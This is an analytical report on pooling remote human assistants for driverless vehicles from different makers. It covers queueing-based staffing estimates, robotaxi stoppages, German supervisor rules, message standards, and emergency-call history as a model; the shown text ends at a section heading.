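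Waymo made a decision of that kind before a storm on 18 November. It had tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet, then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still stalled on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Storms, unlike substation fires, are usually forecast, so the two responses are hard to compare, but a car already taken out of service won't send a request for help or need a tow.

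### Why a pool needs fewer people

Pooling means serving several deployers' requests with one group of staff. The case for it comes from the mathematics of queues, which starts with the offered load (*a*), the average number of staff who would be busy if every request got an immediate answer. If a company's machines send ten requests a minute and each takes one minute to handle, *a* is 10.

Ten assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive independently of one another, the number of busy assistants varies around *a* with a standard deviation of √*a*. A common staffing rule adds a margin in proportion to that variation:

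*c* = *a* + β√*a*

Here *c* is the number of staff, and β measures how cautious the company wants to be. In the standard model of a call centre, about 3 per cent of requests have to wait when β = 2.

For a load of 10, the rule gives 10 + 2 × 3.16, or 17 people after rounding up. Ten such companies with separate teams need 170 people. If they pool their requests, the load is 100 and the rule gives 100 + 2 × 10, or 120 people. The pool provides about the same service with 50 fewer people because one company's busy minute often coincides with another's quiet one. This assumes that any assistant can answer any company's requests.

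Suppose something goes wrong at one company and its load rises from 10 to 25. With a separate team of 17, it falls behind by eight requests a minute. After an hour, 480 requests are waiting and a new one will wait about 28 minutes for an assistant. In the pool, the total load rises only to 115, which 120 people can handle. About half the requests wait, but typically for seconds.

Suppose instead that a regional event raises every company's load by half, to 15. Each separate team of 17 can still manage, though with longer waits than usual. The pool has a load of 150 and only 120 people, so it falls behind by 30 requests a minute. After an hour, a new request waits about 15 minutes. The companies would have been better off with separate teams, because pooling let them cut staff they now need.

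If the pool keeps all 170 people, it can handle both events.

| Event | Ten separate teams of 17 | Pool of 120 | Pool of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | Cope: load 10 each | Copes: load 100 | Copes: load 100 |
| One company's load rises to 25 | That company's team fails | Copes: load 115 | Copes: load 115 |
| Every load rises by half | Cope: load 15 each | Fails: load 150 | Copes: load 150 |

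Pooling therefore improves reliability if the companies keep the people it frees as a reserve. They could still save some money, since a pool of 155 would just get through either event. But every job they cut makes the pool more likely to fail when all of them need it at once, and somebody has to pay for reserve staff who have little to do on most days.

### One member can swamp the others

The pool also exposes its members to each other's failures. If one company's load jumped from 10 to 90, the total would reach 180 and overwhelm the pool of 170, so all ten companies' machines would wait. With separate teams, only that company's machines would wait.

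This objection is serious when one company is much larger than the rest. During the blackout, 829 Waymo cars passed through the affected area, and a small delivery-robot company sharing assistants with Waymo might have waited behind several hundred robotaxis at dark traffic lights. The routing rules could prevent this by guaranteeing each member a minimum number of staff and lending out the rest. In the example, each of the ten companies might have 12 guaranteed assistants, leaving 50 for whichever companies need them most.

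However, the guarantee would be hard to defend in an emergency. An assistant reserved for a warehouse robot might have nothing to do while a robotaxi waits for help in front of an ambulance. The members would probably want a rule that lets urgent requests override the guarantee, and they would have to agree in advance on what counts as urgent.

Waymo already pools its own assistants across several cities. In principle, people who would otherwise be helping cars in Phoenix could help during a surge in San Francisco. This arrangement didn't prevent the backlog. Adding other companies' assistants would have enlarged the pool, but any cars those companies had in San Francisco would have met the same dark traffic lights and could have needed help at the same time.

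### When requests arrive in batches

The square-root rule assumes that one request tells you nothing about when the next will come. A blackout breaks that assumption, because the event that makes one car ask for help makes dozens of others ask too. A rough way to allow for this is to suppose that the requests arrive in batches of *b*, while the batches themselves arrive at random. The staffing rule becomes:

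*c* = *a* + β√(*a*(1 + *b*)/2)

When *b* is 1, this is the original rule. With a load of 100, batches of 50 and β = 2, the margin rises from 20 people to about 101, so the pool needs about 201 people instead of 120. The total work is the same, but more of it arrives at once.

The formula approximates the number of busy assistants with a bell curve, which works best when many separate batches overlap. This example has only two batches a minute, and the true distribution has a longer upper tail, so 201 is probably a little low.

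Pooling can still greatly reduce the number of staff needed if the batches hit different companies at different times. By the same formula, a company with a load of 10 and batches of 50 needs 42 people, so ten separate teams need 420, while a shared pool needs 201. But if the same event always hits all ten companies together, the pool receives batches of 500 and needs about 417 people, so pooling saves almost nothing. The approximation is least accurate in this case, but the principle doesn't depend on it, because companies whose peaks coincide have no spare staff to lend each other.

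A pool's membership therefore matters as much as its size. Ten robotaxi companies in San Francisco would all face the same blackouts, earthquakes and fireworks. A robotaxi company in San Francisco, a trucking company in Texas and a warehouse operator in Ohio would rarely face the same emergency, but their assistants would also have less knowledge in common, which may make it harder to train staff to help all three.

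### Research on staffing remote centres

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) gives the variance behind the batch formula, but it offers its bell-curve approximations only as "a guide for intuition". Most of the paper concerns a more exact method. It studies a system in which a vehicle approaching a difficult spot sends its current state to a centre. Software there simulates many possible next scenes, and a different person answers each one, so the vehicle has a library of answers before it reaches the spot. One request thus creates a batch of tasks, perhaps hundreds.

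Queues with such large batches are hard to analyse directly. Daw and colleagues proved that, as the batches and the staff grow in proportion, the queue behaves more and more like the water in a reservoir. Each batch is a sudden inflow, and the staff drain it gradually. Mathematicians already had tools for calculating how often a reservoir exceeds a given level, which here corresponds to how often the work exceeds the staff's capacity.

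They found that the number of staff has to grow in direct proportion to the size of the batches, but more slowly than the number of batches. If batches of the same size come twice as often, the centre needs less than twice as many people. In one of their examples, drivers in the Los Angeles area covered about twice as many miles as drivers around Minneapolis, but Los Angeles needed only about 1.8 times as many staff. A manager who treats batches as a faster stream of single requests will always hire too few people.

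In Daw and colleagues' result, batches arrive just as often when they are larger, so larger batches also mean more total work, whereas in the worked example above the total stays the same and only the timing changes.

The study's data are old. It took the frequency of requests from California's 2018 disengagement reports, which record when a vehicle under test left autonomous mode. Waymo reported one disengagement for every 11,154 miles and Cruise one for every 5,205. The study combined these rates with travel surveys and taxi records, and assumed that each task took a minute. A disengagement during a test differs from a question to a remote assistant, so the staffing numbers are a poor guide to a fleet in 2026. The mathematics is less dated. The batches of requests came mostly from simulated scenes for a single vehicle, but the study mentions disasters as another possible source, and a blackout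 fits that description well.

*Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a ride-hailing service in which remote drivers do all the driving, and finds that having fewer drivers than vehicles can improve the service. Some vehicles then always stand idle around the city, so a new customer is more likely to have one nearby. The drive to the pick-up point is shorter, and each driver finishes sooner. When demand is high, this can outweigh the loss of drivers. The company can also cut the number of drivers a great deal when demand is low, with little effect on service.

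In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023) simulated Dutch truck delivery tours. The simulated fleets never needed more than 0.6 remote drivers per truck to avoid all delay, and 0.4 was enough if the company accepted small delays. Drivers could switch to another truck while the first was loading or unloading.

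Both results support sharing people among vehicles in normal operation, but neither covers robotaxis that mostly drive themselves or tests a sudden event that affects a whole fleet. Truck loading times are spread across the day, so 0.6 drivers can be enough. A storm that stopped every truck at once would remove that advantage.

### One centre or several

A shared centre can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of requests. If it lost power or its network connection, or received a faulty software update, every member would lose its human backup at once. Emergency-call networks have the same weakness, since one fault can cut off many dispatch centres.

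Suppose any centre, shared or separate, is out of action for nine hours a year. Ten companies would lose 90 company-hours in total either way, but separate centres would usually fail one at a time, while a shared centre would leave all ten companies without backup for the same nine hours. That difference might not matter to a company, but it should matter a lot to a city, because traffic can flow around one stranded fleet more easily than around ten.

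The usual remedy is to split the pool across several sites. If the pool needs 120 people, it could put 60 at each of three sites, so that any two can carry the normal load when the third fails. That takes 180 people, ten more than the separate teams employed, so protecting against a risk that the pool itself created cancels the whole saving in staff. On most days, however, the members have 60 people to spare for surges.

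Three sites help only if they don't fail together. If all three run the same software or depend on the same network operator, one fault can disable all of them. Distance protects against local disasters. At the March hearing, Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines in an emergency. There may be good objections to the arrangement, but a blackout in San Francisco doesn't cut the power in Manila. Waymo's local facilities lost power on the afternoon of the San Francisco blackout, so it began calling some cars back at about 3 p.m. An assistance centre in the city might have lost power at the same time as the traffic lights.

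Spreading staff across several sites also doesn't help a machine that has lost its connection. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police called it a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours.

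*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to the cars losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform, after which each car stopped where it was. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu itself had not published the cause when it resumed service in a few outlying districts in August.

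One passenger quoted by FintecDaily pressed the emergency button and reached customer service in just over ten seconds. The employee could do nothing for the car and could only say that there was a network fault, that staff were on the way, and that the passenger could get out. If several companies had shared the same connection, the stoppage would have been larger.

### More staff, or machines that need less help?

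Reducing requests can be much more effective than hiring. Suppose a blackout raises a pool's load to 400. Under the basic staffing rule, the pool would need 440 people, and more if the requests came in batches. If sending the cars notice of the blackout removes four-fifths of the requests, the load falls to 80, which the normal staff of 120 can handle. A software update also reaches every car in the fleet, whereas the number of assistants has to rise with the number of cars.

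Cutting these requests too far would make the cars less safe. Waymo's cars asked for confirmation because a dark junction can be dangerous, and a car that no longer asks will sometimes be wrong with nobody to correct it. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the software could have managed with less help, but they don't show how many of those crossings an assistant approved, which one would want to know before removing the check.

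A software fix also covers only the problem it was designed for. In less than a year, San Francisco had fleet stoppages from a blackout, a fireworks crowd and a flood. The fix for dark traffic lights did not help with the fireworks crowd on 4 July. People are more adaptable, and the next surge will probably have a cause that nobody has prepared the cars for, so a reserve of staff will still be useful as the software improves. It should include people who can tow and drive. The supervisors discussed whether Waymo could pay workers from companies like DoorDash, the delivery service, to help stalled cars. Those workers would in effect be a shared reserve of field responders.

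The size of the reserve needed depends on what a machine does while it waits. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that a company can't count every stop as safe. In his view, a robotaxi that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for an answer, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of SAE's scale of automation, where a person must be ready to take over. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, meaning they can reach a safe state without a person.

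China may turn a similar idea into law. According to 凤凰网, a draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the driving system to respond reasonably with its own local equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to the remote assistants.

A rule like that would change how many staff a shared pool needs. In the example, an hour into the regional emergency, a new request to the pool of 120 people waited 15 minutes. That delay makes a passenger late if the car is parked at the kerb, but it could block a fire engine if the car is in the middle of a junction. If cars had to wait in junctions, the members would need to keep close to all 170 people.

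## Can machines from different makers use one backup service?

The pool of 120 assistants could replace ten separate teams of 17 only because any assistant could answer any company's request. Real vehicles make that difficult. An assistant suggests a path to a Waymo car but reviews a plan generated by a Motional car, so someone who can help one may not know how to help the other. A shared service therefore needs a message format that works for every vehicle and workstation, and staff who know how each vehicle will respond. German engineers are working on the format, but German training rules would make the staff hard to share.

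### What the messages must contain

Without a shared interface, each maker has to build a separate connection to each backup centre, so ten makers and five centres could need 50 connections. With a shared interface, each maker and each centre builds one connection, so 15 are enough. The interface has to carry at least seven kinds of information.

| Information | Example | What can go wrong without it |
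|---|---|---|
| Identity | Vehicle number, maker, software version | The request goes to someone with no training on that vehicle |
| Position and state | Location, speed, open doors, reason for stopping | A car blocking a junction waits behind one parked at the kerb |
| Question | "May I cross the solid line to pass this lorry?" | The assistant answers a different question |
| Permitted answers | Approve, refuse, stay put | The assistant orders a manoeuvre the vehicle can't perform |
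| Authority | Who may approve, and who may overrule them | An assistant and a police officer give conflicting orders |
| Time limits | How long the car can wait, and when a reply expires | The car acts on an approval after the road has filled up |
| Record | Request, data shown, reply and resulting movement | Nobody can work out who caused a crash |

Position is fairly easy, because software can convert one coordinate system into another. Time is harder. To rank requests, the centre needs to know how long each vehicle can safely wait. The vehicle needs to know how long a reply stays valid, and a reply about a traffic light expires much sooner than one about cones.

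### Two vehicles behind the same lorry

Suppose a lorry breaks down in a narrow street with a solid centre line, and two driverless vehicles from different makers stop behind it and contact the same backup centre. Vehicle A requests approval to cross the line. Vehicle B sends a query about whether the lorry is parked or waiting in traffic, and it can also accept a path that an assistant draws.

The two vehicles report their positions differently, but the centre's software converts them and finds that both are in the same street. It should then give both requests to one assistant, because two assistants working separately might send both vehicles into the oncoming lane at once.

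The assistant sees that the road is clear and approves A's plan. B has not proposed a plan, so the assistant has to draw a path for it. If the shared interface allowed only "approve" and "refuse", B could not use the centre for this problem. If the interface also allowed drawn paths, A might receive a reply that its software couldn't execute.

Then a bus arrives from the other direction and needs both vehicles to back up. A can reverse a few metres on instruction, but B needs a roadside crew to reverse. An assistant who normally helps A might press "reverse" for both and turn to the next request, believing the street is clear.

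One solution is for each request to list the answers that the vehicle can accept at that moment, so that the workstation displays only those. All makers could support a small common set, such as approve, refuse, stop, stay and send someone, and add their own extras. But if most rescues need the extras, the assistants will still need each maker's training, and little of the interface will be common in practice. Optional features have caused similar trouble for buyers of emergency radios.

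### Germany's technical supervisors

Germany has had a legal version of this common set since 2021. A driverless vehicle there needs a technical supervisor, a person who can approve its manoeuvres and switch off its automated driving, usually from a control centre. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the road traffic act, sets out the procedure, and Gesetze im Internet publishes the official text online.

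If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge them. The supervisor must approve a manoeuvre if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. If the vehicle is stuck for some other reason, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre. The vehicle must check that manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. The vehicle must also stop safely by itself if the radio link fails.

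The act therefore defines, at least in outline, the question, the permitted answers and the authority. It is vaguer about time, requiring only that the vehicle alert the supervisor with "sufficient" time in reserve, which an interface standard would have to specify in seconds.

The act also lists 13 kinds of data that the vehicle's keeper must store, including the time of each approval, the transmission delay and every command from outside. The accompanying operating regulation, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), even sets the number of decimal places for coordinates. But it describes the date format with colons and then gives an example with hyphens, a mismatch that might lead a program to reject the record. Officials also have to read the data through the maker's proprietary software or interface, so an authority that inspects ten makers'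 vehicles may need ten programs.

The same regulation would make it hard to pool staff. A supervisor needs an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, a driving licence for the class of vehicle they supervise, and training from the vehicle's manufacturer. Supervisors may use helpers with three years' relevant experience, but the manufacturer must retrain the helpers at least once a year, ending with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

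The keeper can appoint someone else as supervisor, so one centre could presumably work for several deployers. But the law requires the supervisor to be an individual, so the centre would have to route each request to someone with the training for that maker's machines. Each deployer must also notify the authority whenever it adds or replaces a supervisor, so each new recruit at a centre serving ten deployers might require ten notices.

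There is still little regular service to learn from. In February 2026, Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, complained in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* that the move from tests to regular operation had stalled. There has been some progress since. Kellerhoff's *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw* (2026) describes a driverless electric truck without a cab that drives for the supermarket chain Lidl in Hesse with federal approval.

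The tests are limited evidence about remote centres. A test permit requires a technical supervisor to be on site, and although the federal motor authority can grant exemptions from many rules, it can't waive this one. A trial can therefore show that messages reach a control centre and that its staff can answer them, but someone is still beside the vehicle to deal with a failure.

### What ABSOLUT II built and tested

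ABSOLUT II, a project led by Leipzig's public transport company, set out to replace the safety driver in a shuttle with a technical supervisor in a control centre. TU Dresden's *Absolut II* gives its planned dates as October 2023 to September 2026, with 12 partners and a grant of about €12 million. It also explains that the project's economic aim, spreading driverless public transport to places where it would otherwise lose money, can be met only if one employee can handle several vehicles.

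Ruslan Hrushchak, managing director of the project's software partner BitCtrl, described the interface in a June 2026 talk, *Autonome Shuttles*. He said each vehicle sends its messages to a common "data bus", and the control centre, the supervisor's workstation, the testing authority and the passenger booking service take the messages they need from it. A new participant can join without any change to the vehicle, and an untrusted vehicle can't write directly into the control centre's systems.

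The engineers based the messages on VDA 5050, a standard for driverless vehicles in warehouses. It covers orders, actions that the vehicle must take at once, and reports of the vehicle's state. Public transport control rooms use a different family of standards, so the bus translates between them. For example, it converts positions on a map tile into latitude and longitude.

To request help, the vehicle sends a message proposing a manoeuvre, the supervisor approves or refuses it, and an order follows. Each message has a unique number, which should prevent an approval from being matched to the wrong proposal. There are also separate commands for making an emergency stop and lifting it.

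One of Hrushchak's slides shows a state message from the shuttle, which TU Dresden identifies as a Volkswagen e-Crafter van. The "driving" field is false, but the speed fields add up to more than 11 km/h. The slide labels the message as real, but its time stamp is 13 days after the talk, so it may be an edited example and the contradiction may not matter. Still, a shared centre would have to handle such cases, in which both fields are correctly formatted but another company's software would have to determine whether the van was moving.

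By October 2025, the project's partners had connected many of the components into working blocks for the first time, according to TU Dresden's *ABSOLUT II reaches the next milestone* (2025). They planned to test the complete system over the following months.

The different suppliers in ABSOLUT II mostly provided different parts of one system. A May 2026 overview by the transport think tank Agora Verkehrswende (2026) lists only one vehicle maker for the project, Volkswagen. So the project could test whether a vehicle, a workstation and a control centre from different companies work together, but not what happens when A and B stop behind the same lorry. Munich's MINGA project would be a better place to test that, because the overview lists vehicles from MAN, Karsan and Volkswagen for it.

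A larger project, MILA.mobility, is now taking up the problem. dpa-AFX's *Projekt zum autonomen Fahren wird aus Leipzig koordiniert* (2026) reported in September that 30 partners would develop an open platform to connect different makers' vehicles to existing control centres. The total budget is about €57 million, including about €32.6 million of federal money. The partners will start in a virtual laboratory and then move to five test areas, including Leipzig, Munich and rural Ludwigslust-Parchim. The size of the budget suggests that its backers don't think ABSOLUT II fully solved the problem.

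### A common set of states

Two makers could disagree about manoeuvres and still agree on what condition a vehicle is in. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the shuttle company EasyMile have proposed a sequence of states that might help. Their paper, *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025), collects control-centre tasks from 21 earlier works and arranges the driving-related ones in a state diagram.

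In the diagram, a vehicle that needs help first stops with its automated driving still switched on. If the obstacle has gone, the remote operator can let the vehicle continue as planned. If the way is still blocked, the operator can enter or approve an alternative manoeuvre. If neither works, the operator switches off the automated driving, and a field operator goes to the vehicle. After a successful manoeuvre, the remote operator watches the vehicle for a while before ending the session.

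The researchers only had to remove remote driving to fit the diagram to German law, which did not then allow it in regular service. Germany has since made separate rules for remotely driven vehicles. A diagram with a branch that can be removed or restored could be useful for a centre that serves several countries.

Wolf and colleagues also give the control centre two roles. A fleet manager watches many vehicles, while a remote operator helps one at a time, because a person concentrating on one street can't also track a whole fleet. They don't discuss pooling, but with this division, each deployer could keep its own fleet manager and get remote operators from a shared centre.

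The framework is based on published work and expert discussions, and Wolf and colleagues say it still needs tests on real roads. They do not specify how quickly an operator must respond. They also assume that the vehicle always reaches a safe stopping place, but the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan give good reason to doubt this.

Shared terms would also help. The 21 works use different names for the same jobs. Germany's federal motor authority supported harmonised definitions at a parliamentary hearing on the road traffic act (KBA, 2026).

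Even with a perfect set of messages, each vehicle would still need some testing. *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), a report from BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, describes remote operation as a system of systems, in which the vehicle, workstation and network each have their own dynamics and reliability. A shared interface cuts 50 connections to 15, but a careful regulator might still want to see all 50 combinations work.

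Japan has more experience with one person supervising several vehicles than with one service supporting vehicles from different makers. In Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, one remote supervisor watched three driverless carts when the service began in 2023. Japanese operators have also monitored buses in several places from one site. These services show that one person can supervise several distant vehicles, and that a centre need not be in the town it serves. But the Eiheiji carts were slow, shared one design and followed a fixed path, so their ratio of one supervisor to three vehicles is a poor guide to staffing for ten makers' cars in city traffic.

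### Telling every fleet to keep out

Sometimes a message has to travel the other way, from an authority to all the vehicles at once, and emergency geofencing is the main example. California's AB 1777, a law passed in 2024, lets emergency officials send a company the boundaries of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though emptying it may take longer. A car travelling at 25 mph covers more than three-quarters of a mile in two minutes, so it could be well inside the boundary before it receives the order.

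This channel should be easier to standardise than requests for help. The official specifies where the vehicles must not be, and each maker's software works out how to comply, so the fire service doesn't need to know how the cars choose their routes. With a common format, a dispatcher could draw one boundary and send it to every company instead of phoning each one during a fire.

If the message marks the closed area on a flat map, it might close both a freeway and the street underneath. The message should also have an end time, or cars might avoid the area for days. The format needs a "park and wait" instruction as well as "leave", because a car's only exit may be under water. Above all, cars must be able to verify who sent the message, since a forged order on a shared channel could strand every company's fleet instead of just one.

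A construction closure shows both the value and the limits of such messages. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction area and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. An accurate digital notice of the closed lanes might have kept the cars out. It would have been less useful for the encounter with the patrol cars, because officers who slow traffic by hand may not have time to update a map, and a car must obey an officer in front of it even without a message.

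The ban was itself a keep-out order, but it covered one company and a whole class of road. German authorities can act more locally under the Gesetze im Internet regulation. They can suspend approval for an operating area while its roads are temporarily unsuitable, unless the operator proves that the vehicles can still drive there safely. Like the ban, a suspension is a legal order to an operator, and it may be too slow for a burst water main. ABSOLUT II's vehicles use digital hazard warnings and traffic-light data, so a similar channel could carry road closures within seconds.

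It could also carry other news that affects every fleet, such as the power outage notices Waymo arranged for its own cars after the San Francisco blackout. If a power company published outages in a common format, competitors would not each have to build their own system for getting these notices.

### Training, data and early standards

The main difficulty with sharing assistants between makers is that an assistant needs to know what each vehicle will do with an answer. If an assistant marks a lane as closed, one maker's car may merge immediately and another's may wait for a large gap.

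But pooling can be useful even if each assistant knows only some of the systems. In the staffing example, ten companies each have a load of 10. Suppose every assistant needs a yearly course from each maker whose vehicles they help. The companies could form five pairs, two groups of five, or one pool of ten.

| Makers each assistant can help | Assistants on duty | Yearly courses, compared with separate teams |
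|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 1 |
| 2 | 145 | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 130 | 3.8 times |
| 10 | 120 | 7.1 times |

Training everyone on two systems achieves half of the possible staff savings with less than twice as many courses. Training everyone on ten systems instead of five saves only ten more people and nearly doubles the training. On these figures, a few small groups of similar vehicles look more sensible than one universal pool. But the figures are for normal days, and smaller groups would have less spare capacity to lend when one member had an emergency.

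Companies also have a commercial reason to keep rescues in-house. Each rescue pairs a situation the software couldn't handle with a person's solution, which is valuable training data. A company would be reluctant to let a competitor's employees, or a cooperative that competitors partly own, see where its cars get stuck.

A contract could leave the video and sensor data with the deployer, as Fallback AI does by returning recordings to its customers. The shared centre could keep a much smaller record for investigators. German law offers a model, since its list includes positions, approvals and commands, but not the camera footage a developer would most want. Assistants could still notice which company's cars fail most often, so the centre would also need confidentiality rules.

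The public also has an interest in some of this knowledge being shared. If one maker's cars repeatedly misread a type of roadworks sign, other makers' cars may do so too. The German road traffic act allows the federal motor authority to give non-personal records to universities and public research bodies. Researchers could look for common failures without giving any company its rivals' training data.

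An early standard could also lock in the wrong design. Most of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned stationary obstacles, but few did by 2026, so an interface designed around them in 2022 would have been badly out of date by then. VDA 5050 had a similar problem when it was adapted from moving goods in warehouses to carrying passengers, because Hrushchak's team had to add support for doors and passenger requests.

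Waiting also has disadvantages. Hrushchak warns that without a standard, every new connection requires expensive custom work and ties the operator to one supplier. His company sells systems that connect vehicles and control centres, so he has a commercial interest, but a city that has paid for one maker's workstations will still find it harder to buy another maker's buses.

Regulators could standardise the stable parts of the interface now. In ten years, a vehicle will still need an identity, a position, an emergency stop and a record, and closures will still have boundaries and end times. The list of manoeuvres is much less settled, so makers could keep changing it, provided that each vehicle reports to the centre which answers it can accept.

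## How did emergency calling become a shared public service?

Emergency dispatch is the obvious model for a public backup service, so it matters which parts of it people share. The telephone industry settled the stable part early, which was the number callers dial. Britain and the United States each chose a number and left most decisions about staff and equipment to others.

### One number, many answering desks

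In November 1935 a fire in Wimpole Street, London, killed five women. A neighbour who tried to phone the fire brigade got stuck in a queue at the telephone exchange and complained in a letter to *The Times*. In 1937 the Post Office, which ran the telephones, introduced 999 in London. Dialling it set off a buzzer and a light at the exchange, so an operator would take the call before ordinary ones and connect it to the police, fire or ambulance service.

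The 999 service gave Londoners one number for emergencies, priority over other callers and a shared operator who answered first, while each emergency service kept its own control room. The telephone company BT still answers 999 calls for the whole of Britain. Its operators can easily share this work because they mainly need to find out which service the caller wants and where.

In 1957, fire chiefs in the United States asked for a single number for reporting fires, and in 1967 a presidential commission recommended one for all emergencies. That November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecoms regulator, met with AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones. AT&T chose 911 within months. Its plan left out the independent telephone companies, but one of them, the Alabama Telephone Company, started a 911 service in the small town of Haleyville in February 1968,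 two weeks before AT&T started its own first service in Huntington, Indiana.

AT&T's dominance made it quick to choose an emergency number, but finding people to answer the calls took decades. The telephone companies could supply the number and the lines, but local governments had to provide the dispatch centres that answer calls and send responders. Only 26 per cent of Americans could dial 911 in 1979, half could by 1987, and 93 per cent could by 2000. At least 28 Chicago suburbs still had no service in 1989, and some had turned it down because of the cost.

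### Finding the caller

Early systems gave dispatchers little information beyond what the caller said. Enhanced 911 added the caller's number and address, which software looked up in a database. The local telephone company usually maintained the database under a contract with the dispatch centre, and each company had its own format. Public dispatchers therefore depended on a private company's records to know where to send an ambulance.

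Mobile phones have no fixed address, so carriers had to supply the position of the nearest mast and later an estimate of the phone's location. In 1999 Congress made 911 the universal emergency number for mobile phones as well as landlines. American carriers must now connect a 911 call even from a phone with no active service. But Congress did not merge the dispatch centres or give them common equipment. A phone near a county line can still connect to a mast on the other side, which can send the call to the wrong centre.

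Internet telephone services caused worse confusion, because a customer can plug the equipment in anywhere. In 2005 the FCC gave these companies 120 days to offer 911. In 2008 a toddler in Calgary, Canada, died after an internet telephone company's operator had an ambulance sent to the family's old address in Ontario. A driverless car has an advantage here because it must track its own position to drive.

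### How a call travels now

Next Generation 911 replaces telephone circuits with internet technology, so centres can receive text, photos and video and pass them on. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA), which writes the main American standards for emergency calling, identified the need for it in 2000. The transition is far from finished, and many calls pass through a mixture of old and new equipment.

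In the old system, a carrier sends the call to a selective router, a telephone switch that compares the caller's location with the areas nearby centres serve. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) describes how the new networks divide this work among several pieces of software. The table shows a typical route.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually runs it |
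|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Accepts the call and sends it towards the 911 network | Private telephone company |
| Transport and conversion | Carries calls over long distances and turns older signals into internet format | Carrier or specialist contractors |
| Routing network | Screens the call, matches the location to a map and picks a centre | State, regional or local 911 authority, often through a contractor |
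| Dispatch centre | Questions the caller and sends help | Usually a city, county or state agency |

The point where a call enters the routing network is the legal boundary between the carrier and the 911 authority, the public body that runs or oversees that network. JD Supra, summarising an FCC order of July 2024, calls the carrier and the authority the system's two critical actors. Both often hire other companies, so a call can pass through several firms that neither the caller nor the dispatcher has heard of.

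The emergency number and the duty to connect are now nearly universal, but the people and equipment that handle calls are still local. The United States has 5,748 separate 911 platforms, each with its own mix of technology, according to *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Releases First Open-Source NG911 Test Code Repository* (2026), an announcement from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Of the four layers, Americans share the interface nationally and much of the routing regionally, while staff and authority remain mostly local. A "911 for robots" on this model would therefore mean a common way to call and a duty to connect, but not a national workforce, which would go much further than 911 ever has.

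The new routing software also lets centres pool capacity in a limited way. It can apply rules about priority, time of day and workload, so a call could go to a neighbouring centre when the nearest one is full. Staff at the two centres would still have separate employers, and the centres would share capacity only when needed. Robot companies could in principle do the same with their remote assistants.

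### Why two compliant centres may not understand each other

NENA's core standard, called i3, specifies the main parts of a Next Generation network and the interfaces between them. These parts include the software that checks an address, the map lookup that finds the right centre and the router that sends the call there. Abley (NENA's chief technology officer), Fox and Hammad (2026) stress in *NG9-1-1 Conformance & Interoperability* that i3 is only part of the system. Other standards cover the equipment inside dispatch centres, the map data and the incident record. Compliance is voluntary.

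Suppose a caller reports a crash on the border between two counties. The first dispatcher types that a child is trapped and a car is leaking fuel, then transfers the call to the neighbouring county. Both routing networks follow i3, so the caller's voice, number and location arrive. The typed notes are part of the incident record, which needs a different standard to transfer. If the second centre's software doesn't support that standard, the new dispatcher sees the location but not the notes, and has to ask the caller to start again.

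The transfer can also fail earlier if nobody has connected the two networks or agreed when one may send calls to the other. The Critical Infrastructure Resilience Institute's DHS-funded *Final Report NG 9-1-1 Interoperability Testing Program* (2021) warned that following a standard does not guarantee that systems will work together. Local authorities had built each system for their own area and were upgrading in different ways.

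The institute recommended three kinds of test. A conformance test checks one product against the standard. A compatibility test connects two products within one jurisdiction, and an interoperability test runs complete systems across a jurisdictional boundary. In the crash example, both counties' routers could pass a conformance test, because it checks each one separately, but only an interoperability test would show whether the notes get from one county to the other.

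A national task force decided to begin with conformance testing, according to *Interoperability Task Force Drives Progress Toward a System of 911 Systems*. This was sensible because a product that fails to meet the standard when tested alone is unlikely to work well with others, but it postponed the test that matters most to the caller. *NG9-1-1 ISO Lab Testing*, from the Texas A&M Center for Applied Communications and Networks, lists all three kinds of test among the services of a new laboratory, with each conformance test limited to a single element.

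In October 2026 DHS released the first open-source test code, which covers more than 100 of i3's requirements. Buyers can use it to check suppliers' claims for free. That should help, because most suppliers claim to comply, and Abley and colleagues plainly doubt some of those claims. However, running the code takes software skills that a small county may not have, so it might still need the laboratory.

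Converting the whole country will cost around $15 billion, according to the DHS announcement. That is about $2.6 million for each existing platform. California had spent more than $450 million on its version by 2025, when it decided to scrap the design and start again. Robot companies have far fewer systems to reconcile now, which is a good argument for agreeing on at least a basic handover record before every city and company buys its own software.

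### Six hours without 911

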